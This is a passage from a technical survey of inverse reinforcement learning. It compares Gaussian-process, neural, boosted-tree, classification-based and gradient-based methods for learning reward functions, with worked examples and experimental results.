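In Levine and colleagues' version of objectworld, where each object has an inner and an outer colour, GPIRL needed only 16 demonstrations of eight steps to learn rewards that performed as well as the true one. With 32 demonstrations, it also kept its accuracy as the number of colours rose to 12. On a 32 × 32 grid, 12 colours produce 768 yes-or-no features, of which the true rule uses two. FIRL and linear maximum entropy learning improved with more demonstrations but stayed behind GPIRL, even when the linear method had a prior that favours zero weights.

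Continuous distances made the highway task harder for the linear methods, which now did poorly even on their training roads. Levine and colleagues then asked people to drive fast in the simulator but slow down near police. GPIRL learned the intended behaviour from up to 16 of these drives more accurately than the other methods did. Its scores were similar with human and simulated drivers, which suggests that the maximum entropy model describes human mistakes in this task reasonably well.

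### Gridworlds as a test of boosting

Levine and colleagues also ran Abbeel and Ng's method, linear MMP, MMPBoost and LEARCH. They report that GPIRL, FIRL and maximum entropy learning consistently did better than these four, which they leave out of their plots. The full comparison is in a supplement, so the main paper doesn't show how much worse the boosting methods did. In the earlier highway test, standard MMPBoost's feature totals were three to five times as far from the expert's as FIRL's were.

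Linear maximum entropy learning surprisingly outperformed boosting, even though, unlike boosted trees, it can't express the true rule. Part of the reason may be that Levine and colleagues drew the simulated demonstrations from the maximum entropy model, which GPIRL and the linear method assume. MMPBoost and LEARCH instead try to make every demonstration optimal, including its mistakes. But FIRL does that too and still beat them, likely because it uses every state.

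These tests differ greatly from the problems boosting was meant to solve. A route planner has a start and a goal, and each move on Crusher's maps had a predictable result. In objectworld the agent has no destination, and the short, noisy demonstrations give LEARCH little to learn from. Crusher's engineers had also chosen features they expected to matter, while objectworld includes hundreds of irrelevant ones. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods.

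The comparison fairly tests whether a method can pick out a short rule from many features using little data, but it is a poor guide to choosing a method for a vehicle. The 2011 version of GPIRL has to compute a value for every state each time it adjusts the reward, so, like FIRL, it would be impractical on maps the size of Crusher's.

Success on a gridworld doesn't guarantee success elsewhere either. In *Density Matching Reward Learning*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016) recorded people driving a simulated car in three styles and trained several methods on the recordings. Their own method estimates how often the expert is in each situation and rewards the common ones, so it needs no model of the dynamics. The table gives the share of runs on the training roads that ended in a collision.

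| Driving style | Density matching | GPIRL | Linear maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 23.3% | 20% |
| Fast | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Tailgating | 0% | 78.3% | 12.5% |

GPIRL had done well on the same researchers' gridworlds, but here the car it controlled often hit the car it was supposed to follow. A likely cause is that GPIRL, like the linear method, needs a finite list of states. The researchers divided the road into 240 states, with ten positions along one axis, three along the other and eight headings, which is very coarse for following another car closely. The kernel was probably not the cause, because density matching also builds its reward from a kernel.

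### Passing visit counts into a neural network

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that takes the base features of a state and returns its reward. A single hidden unit can represent a conjunction of yes-or-no features. For example, max(0, fast + police − 1) is 1 when both features hold and 0 otherwise, so a negative weight on it penalises speeding near police. Training can produce this unit without anyone specifying it.

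Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the network on every state to get a reward map.
2. Compute the maximum entropy policy for those rewards.
3. Follow that policy's probabilities forward from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.
4. Subtract these from the expert's visits.
5. Pass the differences back through the network and adjust its weights.

In symbols, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

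∂L/∂θ = Σ ( expert visits to s − expected visits to s ) × ∂r(s)/∂θ,

where the sum runs over all states s and θ stands for the network's weights. Suppose the expert always passes a patrol car slowly, while the current policy speeds past it 60 per cent of the time. The difference is −0.6 for the fast state and +0.6 for the slow one, so training pushes the first reward down and the second up. A separate penalty keeps the weights small.

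LEARCH also sets its labels by comparing the expert's visits with the learner's, but it takes the learner's visits from one loss-augmented path, whereas the deep method averages them over all paths. LEARCH then adds a new weak learner, while the deep method adjusts a single network whose size the designer has fixed. If that network has only one linear layer, its update reduces to the difference in feature totals between the expert and the learner, and the method becomes linear maximum entropy learning.

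On objectworld, Wulfmeier and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers and demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. The network matched GPIRL but needed more demonstrations. It also overfitted slightly more as the number of distractor colours grew. GPIRL has an explicit relevance weight for each feature, whereas the network had only a general penalty on its weights.

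### Counting blue cells

Wulfmeier and colleagues also designed a harder test called binaryworld. Every cell is red or blue at random, and the nine base features record the colours of the cell and its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The network learned this rule with high accuracy on both the training grid and new ones. GPIRL's rewards were too smooth and often wrong for patterns that were not in its training data, and BNP-FIRL also did badly.

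The kernel fails because similar features don't imply similar rewards here. Turning one red cell blue can change the reward from positive to negative, although the other eight features stay the same. Two patterns with the same positive reward can differ in eight of the nine features. Relevance weights don't help, because all nine features matter equally.

For conjunctions, the problem is the number of patterns. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that BNP-FIRL would need 2⁹ = 512 conjunctions. In fact 252 are enough, one for each pattern with four or five blue cells, since all the other rewards are zero. That is still far too many to learn from a modest set of demonstrations. A network can add up the nine features to get the number of blue cells, n, and then needs only four hidden units:

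r = max(0, n−3) − 3 max(0, n−4) + 3 max(0, n−5) − max(0, n−6).

This equals 1 when n is 4, −1 when n is 5, and 0 for every other count. If the designer had supplied n as a base feature, the task would also have been much easier for GPIRL.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) solved the problem by adding a layer of Gaussian processes. One set turns the base features into new, unnamed ones, and another turns those into rewards. On binaryworld, this method and GPIRL both did reasonably well on the training grid, but the two-layer method did much better on new grids. States with the same reward formed clear clusters in the learned features, though they had been mixed in with other states in the original ones.

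Jin and colleagues also tested LEARCH on binaryworld, where it did badly. They describe it as a linear model, which is true with linear weak learners but not with trees or neural networks. Small trees would probably have struggled too, since a leaf can't identify a count of exactly four without testing all nine cells. But unless researchers specify the weak learner, a poor LEARCH score on a gridworld may not be evidence about boosted trees. LEARCH still appears in such comparisons, for example in a robotics lecture by Songhwai Oh that compares nine methods by expected value difference.

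### Cost as the data grow

Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that networks suit robots that collect demonstrations throughout their working lives. The time to compute a reward with a network depends only on the network's size, while GPIRL has to compare the state with every inducing point. If the points include all the demonstrated states, 16 demonstrations of eight steps produce at most 128 points, and 128 demonstrations produce at most 1,024. Inverting K takes about 512 times as much work with 1,024 points as with 128. A designer can cap the number of points, but a complicated reward needs many of them.

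This advantage applies to the reward function but not to planning. The deep method still computes a policy and expected visits for the whole state space in every round, which requires the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

### Learning from the raw grid

In most of these tests, the designer had already measured the distance to each colour or listed the neighbouring cells. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried a version whose input records only which objects are in each cell. The first two of the network's five layers use 3 × 3 filters, which combine each cell's values with those of its eight neighbours. With enough demonstrations, this network approached the accuracy of the one that received the designed features. It could not have done better, because the true rewards in both tests depend directly on those features.

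This automates more of the designer's work than boosting or conjunctions do, since the network has to discover that distance or a count matters. But the designer still chose the filters. Two layers of 3 × 3 filters cover a 5 × 5 square, so an object three cells to the left of a cell cannot affect that cell's reward, however many demonstrations there are. The filters play the same role as the blur widths in MMPBoost's photographs. They also require a regular grid. The input was not fully "raw" either, because it already identified every object and its colour, which a robot would first have to extract from camera images.

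### Reading a kernel, a network and a list

A designer can check a reward learned with GPIRL by looking at the relevance weights, which show which features matter. For the police task, the weights should be large for speed and distance to the police, and the centre of the S-shaped curve should be near two car-lengths. The weights don't show what the driver prefers, because reversing the sign of every reward leaves the best kernel for those rewards unchanged. The same weights could therefore describe a driver who speeds up near police. The weights also depend on the units of measurement, so a small weight doesn't always mean an irrelevant feature.

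The preference itself is visible only in the rewards, so Levine and colleagues coloured a road according to the reward for driving on it at top speed. GPIRL's map showed penalties around police vehicles, much like the true reward, while the maps from FIRL and linear maximum entropy learning did not. A Gaussian process can also estimate how uncertain each reward is. Levine and colleagues used only the average prediction, but they suggest that a cautious policy could avoid uncertain states, or that the algorithm could request demonstrations there.

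A network's individual weights are rarely interpretable, and the standard version gives no measure of uncertainty. The network's reward map is as easy to plot as GPIRL's, and one can change one feature at a time to see how the reward changes. Varying features this way works well for binaryworld, which has only 512 possible inputs, but not for an objectworld with hundreds of features.

Each entry in a list of conjunctions contains both a condition and a preference, as in "fast and police, −3". Short lists are easiest to check. Even BNP-FIRL's short list for objectworld required some addition to interpret, and FIRL's much longer list would be hard for anyone to review.

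### Reward networks that use the wrong features

Neural networks have since become a common way to represent rewards, and researchers now apply them to much richer inputs than objectworld's, but distractors remain a problem. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trained maximum entropy reward networks for a robot arm that hands a person a mug. The input was 19 numbers giving the positions and rotations of the arm and the things around it. A user might care only about keeping the mug away from a laptop, but the networks also learned from coincidences in the other numbers.

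In their remedy, the user adds an instruction to each demonstration, and a large language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter for it. Training then adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises any resulting change in the reward. A network given the same instructions but trained without this penalty needed on average 4.7 times as much data to do as well. On a real robot arm, the penalty reduced the reward lost to wrong path choices by 44.8 per cent, or by 59.4 per cent when the researchers supplied perfect relevance labels. Deleting the numbers that the language model marked irrelevant worked poorly, because the network could not use a number deleted by mistake.

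GPIRL's relevance weights come from the demonstrations alone, so they can't separate two features that always occur together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested reward networks on such a pair of features, using comparisons between pairs of recordings instead of demonstrations. The preferred recording always showed a robot picking up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube was always red. The network's accuracy was 98 per cent on new pairs with the same colours but only 54 per cent when the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, the swap reduced accuracy from 83 to 17 per cent, far below chance, so the network's preferences depended mostly on colour.

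Adding a second task in which the larger cube was blue barely helped, even though it showed that colour was not a reliable guide. With both tasks and no camera images, accuracy on swapped colours was 60 per cent. It rose to 82 per cent when each comparison included the reason "the cube is larger" and training required that reason to account for the preference.

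## Boosting without repeated planning

MMPBoost and LEARCH run a planner on every training map in every round, because the labels for the next tree come from the planned paths. This works for route planning, where engineers know what each move does and a fast search can skip most of the map. In many other problems, actions have random outcomes, so the planner has to find the best action in every state instead of a single path.

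*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how much computation repeated planning takes. With |A| actions and |S| states, one sweep of the simplest planning method takes about |A||S|² operations and only multiplies the error by the discount factor. A state made up of five measurements, each divided into 20 levels, has 3.2 million possible values. With five actions, a sweep then takes about 50 trillion operations if any state can lead to any other. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 460 sweeps at a discount factor of 0.99, and boosting would need to solve the planning problem again every round. Planning on road networks is much easier because each road segment leads to only a few others. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps route model with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips.

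Unknown dynamics are a separate obstacle. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) infer payment fraudsters' goals. Whether a payment succeeds depends partly on account balances that the researchers can't fully observe, so they adapted the payment company's risk-control system to simulate the outcomes. Their method alternates between updating the reward and improving a policy for it. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) note that such alternation often makes training unstable when the reward and the policy compete.

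Two methods need only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state. They require neither planning nor a model of the dynamics.

### Scoring actions instead of paths

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, call their method RCAL. It learns a score q(s,a) for each action in each state, and the learner takes the action with the highest score. The first part of the objective is the margin that Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa had used for choosing footsteps and grasps:

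J(q) = (1/N_E) Σᵢ [ max over a { q(sᵢ,a) + l(sᵢ,a) } − q(sᵢ,aᵢ) ].

Here aᵢ is the expert's action in state sᵢ, N_E is the number of demonstrated steps, and l is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. The objective is zero when the expert's action outscores all the others by at least 1. It has the same form as the Maximum Margin Planning objective, but the maximum is over a handful of actions instead of all the paths on a map, so a program can check each one.

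This objective alone does not account for where actions lead. In earlier work, Piot and colleagues found that such classifiers did well when rewards came quickly, but that inverse reinforcement learning did better when the reward was sparse, meaning zero in most states. With a sparse reward, an action may lead to a reward only many steps later.

RCAL takes the consequences into account by treating q as if it were Q\*, the value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. As in ValueWalk, any set of scores then implies a reward, which is the action's score minus γ times the best score in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. If the expert's action has the highest score in every state, the expert is optimal under this reward. Since the probabilities of the next states are unknown, Piot and colleagues replace the average with the one next state in the recording:

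R̂ⱼ = q(sⱼ,aⱼ) − γ max_b q(s′ⱼ,b).

They then minimise

J(q) + (λ/N_P) Σⱼ |R̂ⱼ|,

where the sum runs over N_P recorded transitions. These include the expert's and can also include others, such as recordings of random driving. Penalising absolute values tends to make many of the implied rewards exactly zero, whereas penalising squares would mostly shrink the large ones.

The penalty carries information to states that the expert never visited. Suppose the expert's action at junction B has a score of 0.5, and every action at junction D has a score of 0. The expert never visited junction C, but a recorded random drive includes a right turn from C to B and a left turn from C to D. If the scores at B and D stay fixed and γ is 0.99, the penalty is lowest when the scores at C are 0.495 for turning right and 0 for turning left, so the learner turns right.

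Using a single recorded outcome biases the scores when outcomes are random. Suppose an action with no reward leads to a state worth 10 in 60 per cent of cases and to a worthless one otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the correct score is 5.4, which gives an average penalty of 4.32. A score of 9, which treats the good outcome as certain, gives a lower average penalty of 3.6. Piot and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a small penalty guarantees small implied rewards. The reverse can fail because correct scores can have a large penalty, as in this example.

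### Boosted trees without a chosen basis

A designer would need a basis, a list of functions of the state and action to add up, to minimise this objective with a weighted sum. Piot and colleagues boost small classifiers instead. In each round, they compute the functional gradient and turn it into a training set for a classification tree.

| State and action | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's state and action | −1 | 1 |
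| The expert's state, with the action that has the highest score plus margin | +1 | 1 |
| A recorded state and action | Sign of R̂ⱼ | λN_E/N_P |
| The state that followed, with its highest-scoring action | Opposite sign | γλN_E/N_P |

The algorithm subtracts a multiple of the tree's output from q, so a label of +1 lowers the score. If a transition has a positive implied reward, the labels lower the score of the action taken and raise the best score in the next state. Both changes bring the implied reward closer to zero.

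All scores start at zero, so every implied reward is also zero and the first tree learns only from the expert's choices. The step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 30 trees, every score lies between about −4 and 4, a range wide enough for margins of 1.

The trees split directly on the state variables and the action, so the designer supplies these variables but doesn't have to supply basis functions. The designer must, however, assume that the reward is sparse and use λ to set how strongly to enforce this. The assumption suits a task with a single goal or rare collisions, but it would suit the San Francisco taxi data poorly because every road segment there has a cost. The sparsity penalty also makes the objective non-convex, and Piot and colleagues acknowledge that boosting may not find the global minimum.

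### A busy highway and randomly generated problems

Piot and colleagues compared RCAL with the same boosted classifier without the penalty. They also compared it with two methods that infer a linear reward from recorded transitions: relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning and SCIRL, which finds the reward through classification. Both of these then need a separate algorithm to learn a policy from the recorded transitions. They scored each method by how far its policy's value fell short of the expert's, as a fraction of the expert's value.

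On a simulated three-lane highway, the expert's reward favoured speed and penalised leaving the road and, more heavily, collisions. Each training set had five expert drives. With no other data, RCAL did better than plain boosted classification, and the two linear methods failed because the policy-learning algorithm did not converge. Piot and colleagues then added 100 random drives of ten steps each. RCAL and SCIRL then performed about equally well, though RCAL needed less expert data to reach that level, and plain classification did much worse.

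RCAL used 30 trees, while SCIRL used 3,645 features, one for each combination of the 729 states and five actions. These numbers aren't directly comparable because a tree can contain many splits, and Piot and colleagues don't report the size of their trees. Not having to design a basis is still useful.

The other test used 100 randomly generated decision processes with up to 100,000 states, in which each action led to a cluster of neighbouring states. A tenth of the states had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. RCAL again did best, slightly ahead of plain classification when it had only expert data and far ahead when it also had random transitions. About ten trees were enough with expert data alone, but with random transitions the results were still improving at 30 trees.

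Both problems had sparse rewards, as RCAL assumes, and λ was 0.1 throughout. The linear methods also depended on a policy-learning algorithm that often failed, so the comparison is weak evidence of the quality of their rewards. Piot and colleagues did not check the reward implied by RCAL's scores or use it in a new environment. They showed that boosting can imitate an expert well without planning, but imitation is easier than recovering a reward that transfers.

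### One classification and a few regressions

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, set out to recover the reward itself. They use the same maximum entropy model of behaviour as GPIRL, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. Writing π(a|s) for the expert's probability of taking action a in state s, they start from the observation that

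r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

is already a reward that explains the behaviour. Under this model, the value of a state is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With this reward and no future value, the sum is just the total of the probabilities, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Every state therefore has the same value, so planning ahead gains nothing, and choosing actions by their immediate rewards reproduces the expert's probabilities.

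Every other reward that explains the behaviour has the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) c(s′),

where c can assign any number to each state. Along a path, what the formula adds in one state it takes away in the step before, so only the starting state's c remains in the discounted total. That doesn't depend on the actions, so it can't change which ones are best.

To pick one of these rewards, the designer specifies a normalisation:

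Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) for every state,

where μ gives each action a weight and the weights in a state sum to 1. For example, the designer can put all the weight on one reference action and set its reward to zero, or weight all actions equally and set their average to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one bounded reward then fits. Their method, which they call GenPQR, finds it as follows.

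1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm u(s,a) of its predicted probabilities.
2. Set Q to 0. For each recorded transition, compute u(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(b|s′) Q(s′,b), then train a regression model to predict this number from s and a. The model becomes the new Q.
3. Repeat step 2 a few times.
4. Return r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

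The loop in steps 2 and 3 computes the value of following the fixed policy μ. It doesn't search for an optimal policy, and it uses regressions in place of the transition probabilities.

The regressions matter whenever an action has later consequences. Suppose a walker at the foot of a hill can go home or climb, and at the top can go home or stay for the view. Going home gives a reward of 0 and ends the walk, climbing gives −1, and staying for the view gives +2 and ends the walk. Going home is the reference action. With γ = 0.9, the maximum entropy model gives the frequencies below.

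| Place and action | Frequency | u | Q | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot, go home | 29% | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Foot, climb | 71% | −0.34 | −2.25 | −1 |
| Top, go home | 12% | −2.13 | −2.13 | 0 |
| Top, stay | 88% | −0.13 | −0.13 | +2 |

Walkers rarely go straight home from the top, which means that being there is worth a lot. From the frequencies at the foot alone, the walker would seem to enjoy climbing, since u is 0.91 higher for climbing than for going home. The regression corrects for this by carrying 0.9 × −2.13 back to the climb, which lowers its Q to −2.25, 1 below the Q for going home. The recovered reward for climbing is therefore −1, the correct value.

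### What the normalisation decides

Van der Laan and colleagues show that all these rewards rank policies the same way under the same dynamics and discount factor. The choice among them matters when either changes, as in a transfer environment.

The driver who slows down for the police shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the driver goes fast 88 per cent of the time on empty stretches and 12 per cent of the time near police, on the road where the car moves to the next stretch at either speed. If driving slowly is the reference action, its reward is always 0, and driving fast earns +2 on an empty stretch and −2 near police. If the two actions' rewards must average zero instead, driving slowly near police earns +1, the same as driving fast on an empty stretch. On a highway where a slow car can stay beside a patrol car, only the second reward gives the car a reason to stay there. FIRL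 had the same problem on this road because it chose the most uniform reward. In GenPQR the designer makes the choice explicitly, but still can't tell from the demonstrations whether it is right.

The designer can sometimes replace this assumption with a measurement. Van der Laan and colleagues consider a second source of data that records the state and how well things turned out, but not the action. A regression on these data estimates the expert's average reward g(s) in each state, and μ is then the expert's own policy. In a simulation with 20 actions and 2,500 expert trajectories of ten steps each, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.44 with a reference action whose true reward was zero. Adding 100 trajectories of outcome data did not help (0.45), but 250 lowered the error to 0.32 and 5,000 lowered it to 0.21.

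### Error bounds and rarely chosen actions

Each regression step shrinks the remaining error from the starting guess by a factor of γ, apart from new errors in the regression itself. The number of steps therefore only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of observations. Van der Laan and colleagues also bound the error in the reward:

reward error ≤ √C [ regression error + ( 1 + γ√(CD)/(1 − γ) ) × classification error ].

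C is the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s), and D, which is at least 1, measures how far the states in the recordings differ from those that policy μ would visit. Suppose the expert takes the reference action only 1 per cent of the time in some state. Then C is 100, and with γ = 0.9 the bound multiplies the regression error by 10 and the classification error by at least 910. Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound, but it is a good reason to choose a reference action that the expert takes often.

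Rare actions also cause problems when they aren't the reference. If a driver never speeds near police, the estimated probability of speeding there should approach zero, and its logarithm should approach minus infinity. We can then tell from the recordings that speeding is much worse, but not how much worse. In the main experiments, van der Laan and colleagues kept all probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which prevents infinite rewards but makes the result depend on these limits. GenPQR therefore suits experts who vary their choices, while RCAL can learn from an expert who always does the same thing, because it only requires a margin of 1.

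The guarantee for the regressions also assumes that the chosen type of model can represent the target of every step exactly, which small trees may not be able to do.

### Trees and neural networks in the regressions

GenPQR lets the designer choose the classifier and the regression model, so either can use boosted trees. Van der Laan and colleagues tested boosted trees in the regressions, using LightGBM, a standard boosting program. Their simulation had five actions, states described by five continuous measurements, and 1,000 training trajectories of ten steps each. They estimated the expert's policy either with a neural classifier or with adversarial training, in which one network learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

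| Method | Policy estimate | Later steps | Squared error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR | Classifier | Neural network | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR | Classifier | Boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| GenPQR | Adversarial | Neural network | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GenPQR | Adversarial | Boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.41 |
| DeepPQR | Adversarial | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | None separate | Neural network | 1.17 | 0.35 |

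DeepPQR, an older method, first estimates values using only the steps where the expert took the reference action. With the same classifier, boosted trees took less than half as long as neural networks but had almost three times the error.

The settings probably explain part of this gap. The trees had four regression steps and the networks eight. With γ = 0.9, up to 66 per cent of the initial error can remain after four steps, compared with 43 per cent after eight. Each boosted regression also had only 30 rounds with a step size of 0.05, which would remove only 79 per cent of the difference between the starting prediction and the targets even if every tree fitted the remaining error perfectly. More rounds and more steps might narrow the gap, but would make the trees slower. As it stands, the experiment supports the reduction to classification and regression, but not using boosted trees within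 it.

An early version of the paper tested the approach on small grids, with a neural classifier and the true transition probabilities in place of the regressions. On an 8 × 8 grid with a nonlinear reward, the learned policy's most likely action matched the expert's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for maximum entropy learning. Maximum entropy learning could represent only a linear reward in this test, so much of its disadvantage came from the features.

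Flexible reward-learning methods usually don't provide valid confidence intervals. The same group's follow-up, *Efficient Inference For Inverse Reinforcement Learning And Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025), develops a way to correct these methods' bias so that researchers can draw statistical conclusions from the estimated reward.

Boosted trees are uncommon in reinforcement learning, and *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026), which uses LightGBM to play games, describes gradient boosting as underexplored there. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2025) adapts boosted trees to learning behaviour from a known reward, because neural networks have difficulty with structured and categorical data. Payment records contain this kind of data, such as countries, devices and card details. He et al. nevertheless used a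 linear reward and wrote the conjunctions by hand, such as "the last payment was rejected as risky, and the card changed but the device did not". They wanted analysts to be able to trace each part of a score to a specific behaviour.

### Single trees learned from comparisons

A single small tree is easier to read than a sum of 30 trees, and several researchers have used one as a reward. They mostly learn the tree from preferences between pairs of recordings rather than from demonstrations. Fitting a reward to preferences requires no planning, because a program only has to add up the reward along each recording and compare the totals.

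Bewley and Lécué (2022) developed an algorithm that requests such comparisons while the agent is learning and represents the reward as a tree. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each branching point tests a state-action pair and each leaf returns a reward. Bewley and Lécué learned these trees from small amounts of human and simulated feedback in several environments, then inspected them to find faults in the reward. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) trains a whole reward tree at once by gradient descent, without hand-crafted input features.

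Li (2025) applied a decision tree to language models, where a reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Li trained the last layer of an existing reward model on human ratings, so that it could rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A tree with at most three tests in a row then predicted the preferred answer from the differences between the two answers' ratings. Li chose this depth using held-out data.

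On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the larger version scored 95.4, compared with 94.3 for the model it was built on. A smaller version scored 94.5, compared with 93.1 for its base model. Li doesn't report how a weighted sum of the same five ratings would have scored, so the gain may come from the extra training on human ratings rather than from the tree. The tree also explains only the last step, since a neural network with billions of parameters still produces the ratings.

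Another drawback of using differences is that the preferences may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose the tree picks the more helpful answer if the helpfulness ratings differ by more than 1, and otherwise the more correct one. Take three answers with helpfulness ratings of 2, 1.2 and 0.4 and correctness ratings of 0, 1 and 2. The third beats the second and the second beats the first, both on correctness, but the first beats the third on helpfulness. No single reward for each answer can reproduce these choices.

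Li's scores are from the original RewardBench. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced its successor, *RewardBench 2*, a little over four months later. They warned that progress in evaluating reward models had not brought matching gains when developers used the models.

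## Candidate features generated from state variables or from the policy

FIRL and BNP-FIRL build conjunctions from yes-or-no conditions, and the Gaussian process method learns relevance weights for similar conditions, but a designer has to write the conditions first. Several researchers have since tried to generate these conditions from the expert's policy, the state variables or a language model's general knowledge.

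### Features that make the gradient zero

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), derives reward features from the expert's policy. The method, CR-IRL, describes the policy by a formula with k adjustable parameters θ. If the expert's policy is the best that the formula allows, no small change in θ can raise its total reward J, so the gradient is zero:

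∇J = Σ d(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a) = 0.

The sum is over state-action pairs, where d(s,a) is the discounted number of visits and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. Metelli and colleagues fit the formula for π to the demonstrations and estimate d by counting visits, which leaves Q as the only unknown. The gradient has k components, so the condition is a set of k linear equations in Q. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine, returns functions that span all the solutions. These functions are the value features, and finding them requires no planner or model of the dynamics.

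For example, suppose a driver on an open road travels at 49, 50 or 51 mph with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The policy formula has one parameter, which shifts probability towards the higher speeds or the lower ones. The values of ∇log π for the three speeds are −1, 0 and +1, so the condition becomes

¼ Q(51) − ¼ Q(49) = 0.

Driving at 49 mph must be as good as driving at 51 mph, since each is 1 mph from the target speed of 50 mph. This gives one equation in three unknowns, the values at the three speeds, so there are two value features. One is a constant, and the other is a function that is 1 at 50 mph and 0 at 49 and 51 mph.

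CR-IRL turns value features into reward features by subtracting each feature's average under the expert's policy in the same state. The result is an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's average choice. In the example, the constant becomes zero, and the other feature becomes +0.5 at 50 mph and −0.5 at 49 and 51 mph.

### The second-order rule

The gradient is also zero at a minimum. If we reverse the sign of the driver's reward, the equation still holds even though 50 mph is now the worst speed. The second derivative of J distinguishes the two cases, since it is −0.25 for the original reward and +0.25 for the reversed one.

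With several parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Metelli and colleagues look for the reward under which J curves downwards as sharply as possible, so that departing from the expert's policy costs the most. This is similar in spirit to the margin in Maximum Margin Planning. Solving the problem exactly is too slow for most applications, so they use a simpler rule:

1. Estimate the Hessian for each reward feature from the recorded trajectories.
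2. Discard any feature under which J curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.
3. Reverse the sign of any feature under which J curves upwards.
4. Weight the remaining features in proportion to their total curvature, scaled so that the squared weights sum to 1.

Two features with total curvatures of −3 and −4 receive weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The rule can miss the best reward because a discarded feature might have been useful when combined with others.

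### The policy formula replaces the feature list

Suppose the formula can set the probability of each speed separately. If one speed were better than another, moving probability towards it would raise the total reward, so the gradient is zero only when all three speeds have the same value. Only the constant feature meets this condition, and subtracting its average leaves a reward of zero.

The same thing happens in any problem where the formula can set every probability independently and the expert takes each action at least occasionally. Metelli and colleagues warn that a policy with many parameters may overfit, but in this extreme case the method recovers nothing. The one-parameter formula works because it treats 49 and 51 mph as slips around an intended speed. The designer no longer lists reward features, but has to choose a formula that separates the expert's intentions from noise.

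Metelli and colleagues tested CR-IRL on three tasks and plotted how quickly a new learner improved with each reward. In Taxi, a driver on a grid picks up and delivers a passenger. With 100 expert trajectories, the learner improved faster under CR-IRL's reward than under the true one, even when the expert chose actions at random a tenth of the time. Maximum entropy learning did worse with the same constructed features, partly because it had to estimate the dynamics from the trajectories.

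The second task was a linear-quadratic control problem, in which the expert's action is a fixed multiple of the state plus noise. With 20 demonstrations, the learner approached the expert's multiple faster and more closely using CR-IRL's reward than using the true reward. CR-IRL's reward also beat an earlier gradient method that used hand-chosen features (squares or absolute values of the state and action). In Car on the Hill, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb, a learner using CR-IRL's reward again improved faster than one using the true reward, and it outperformed direct imitation of the expert.

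A learner can learn faster from an advantage than from the true reward because an advantage already includes an action's later consequences. The true reward in Taxi comes mostly on delivery, so a learner has to work out which early moves led to it. With an exact advantage, it could take the action with the highest immediate reward. But those consequences depend on the training environment. If someone closed a road, the reward would still favour turning into it. CR-IRL's reward is also defined only for the state-action pairs that the expert visited. For other pairs, the designer can assign a penalty or, in continuous problems, average the values of nearby pairs. Fast learning on the original task is therefore weak evidence that the reward would transfer.

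### Squares and products of the state variables

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate candidate features from the variables that describe the state, such as a cart's position and speed. They use the variables themselves, their squares and the product of every pair. This gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates for d variables, or 14 for four variables and 27 for six.

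Products and squares of state variables let a weighted sum represent conjunctions and preferences for intermediate values, which it cannot do with the variables alone. If "fast" and "police" are each 1 or 0, their product is the conjunction "fast and police". If b is the brightness of a photograph on a scale from 0 to 1, b − b² is highest at 0.5, so a reward can favour a mid-grey road. A conjunction of three conditions would need a product of three variables.

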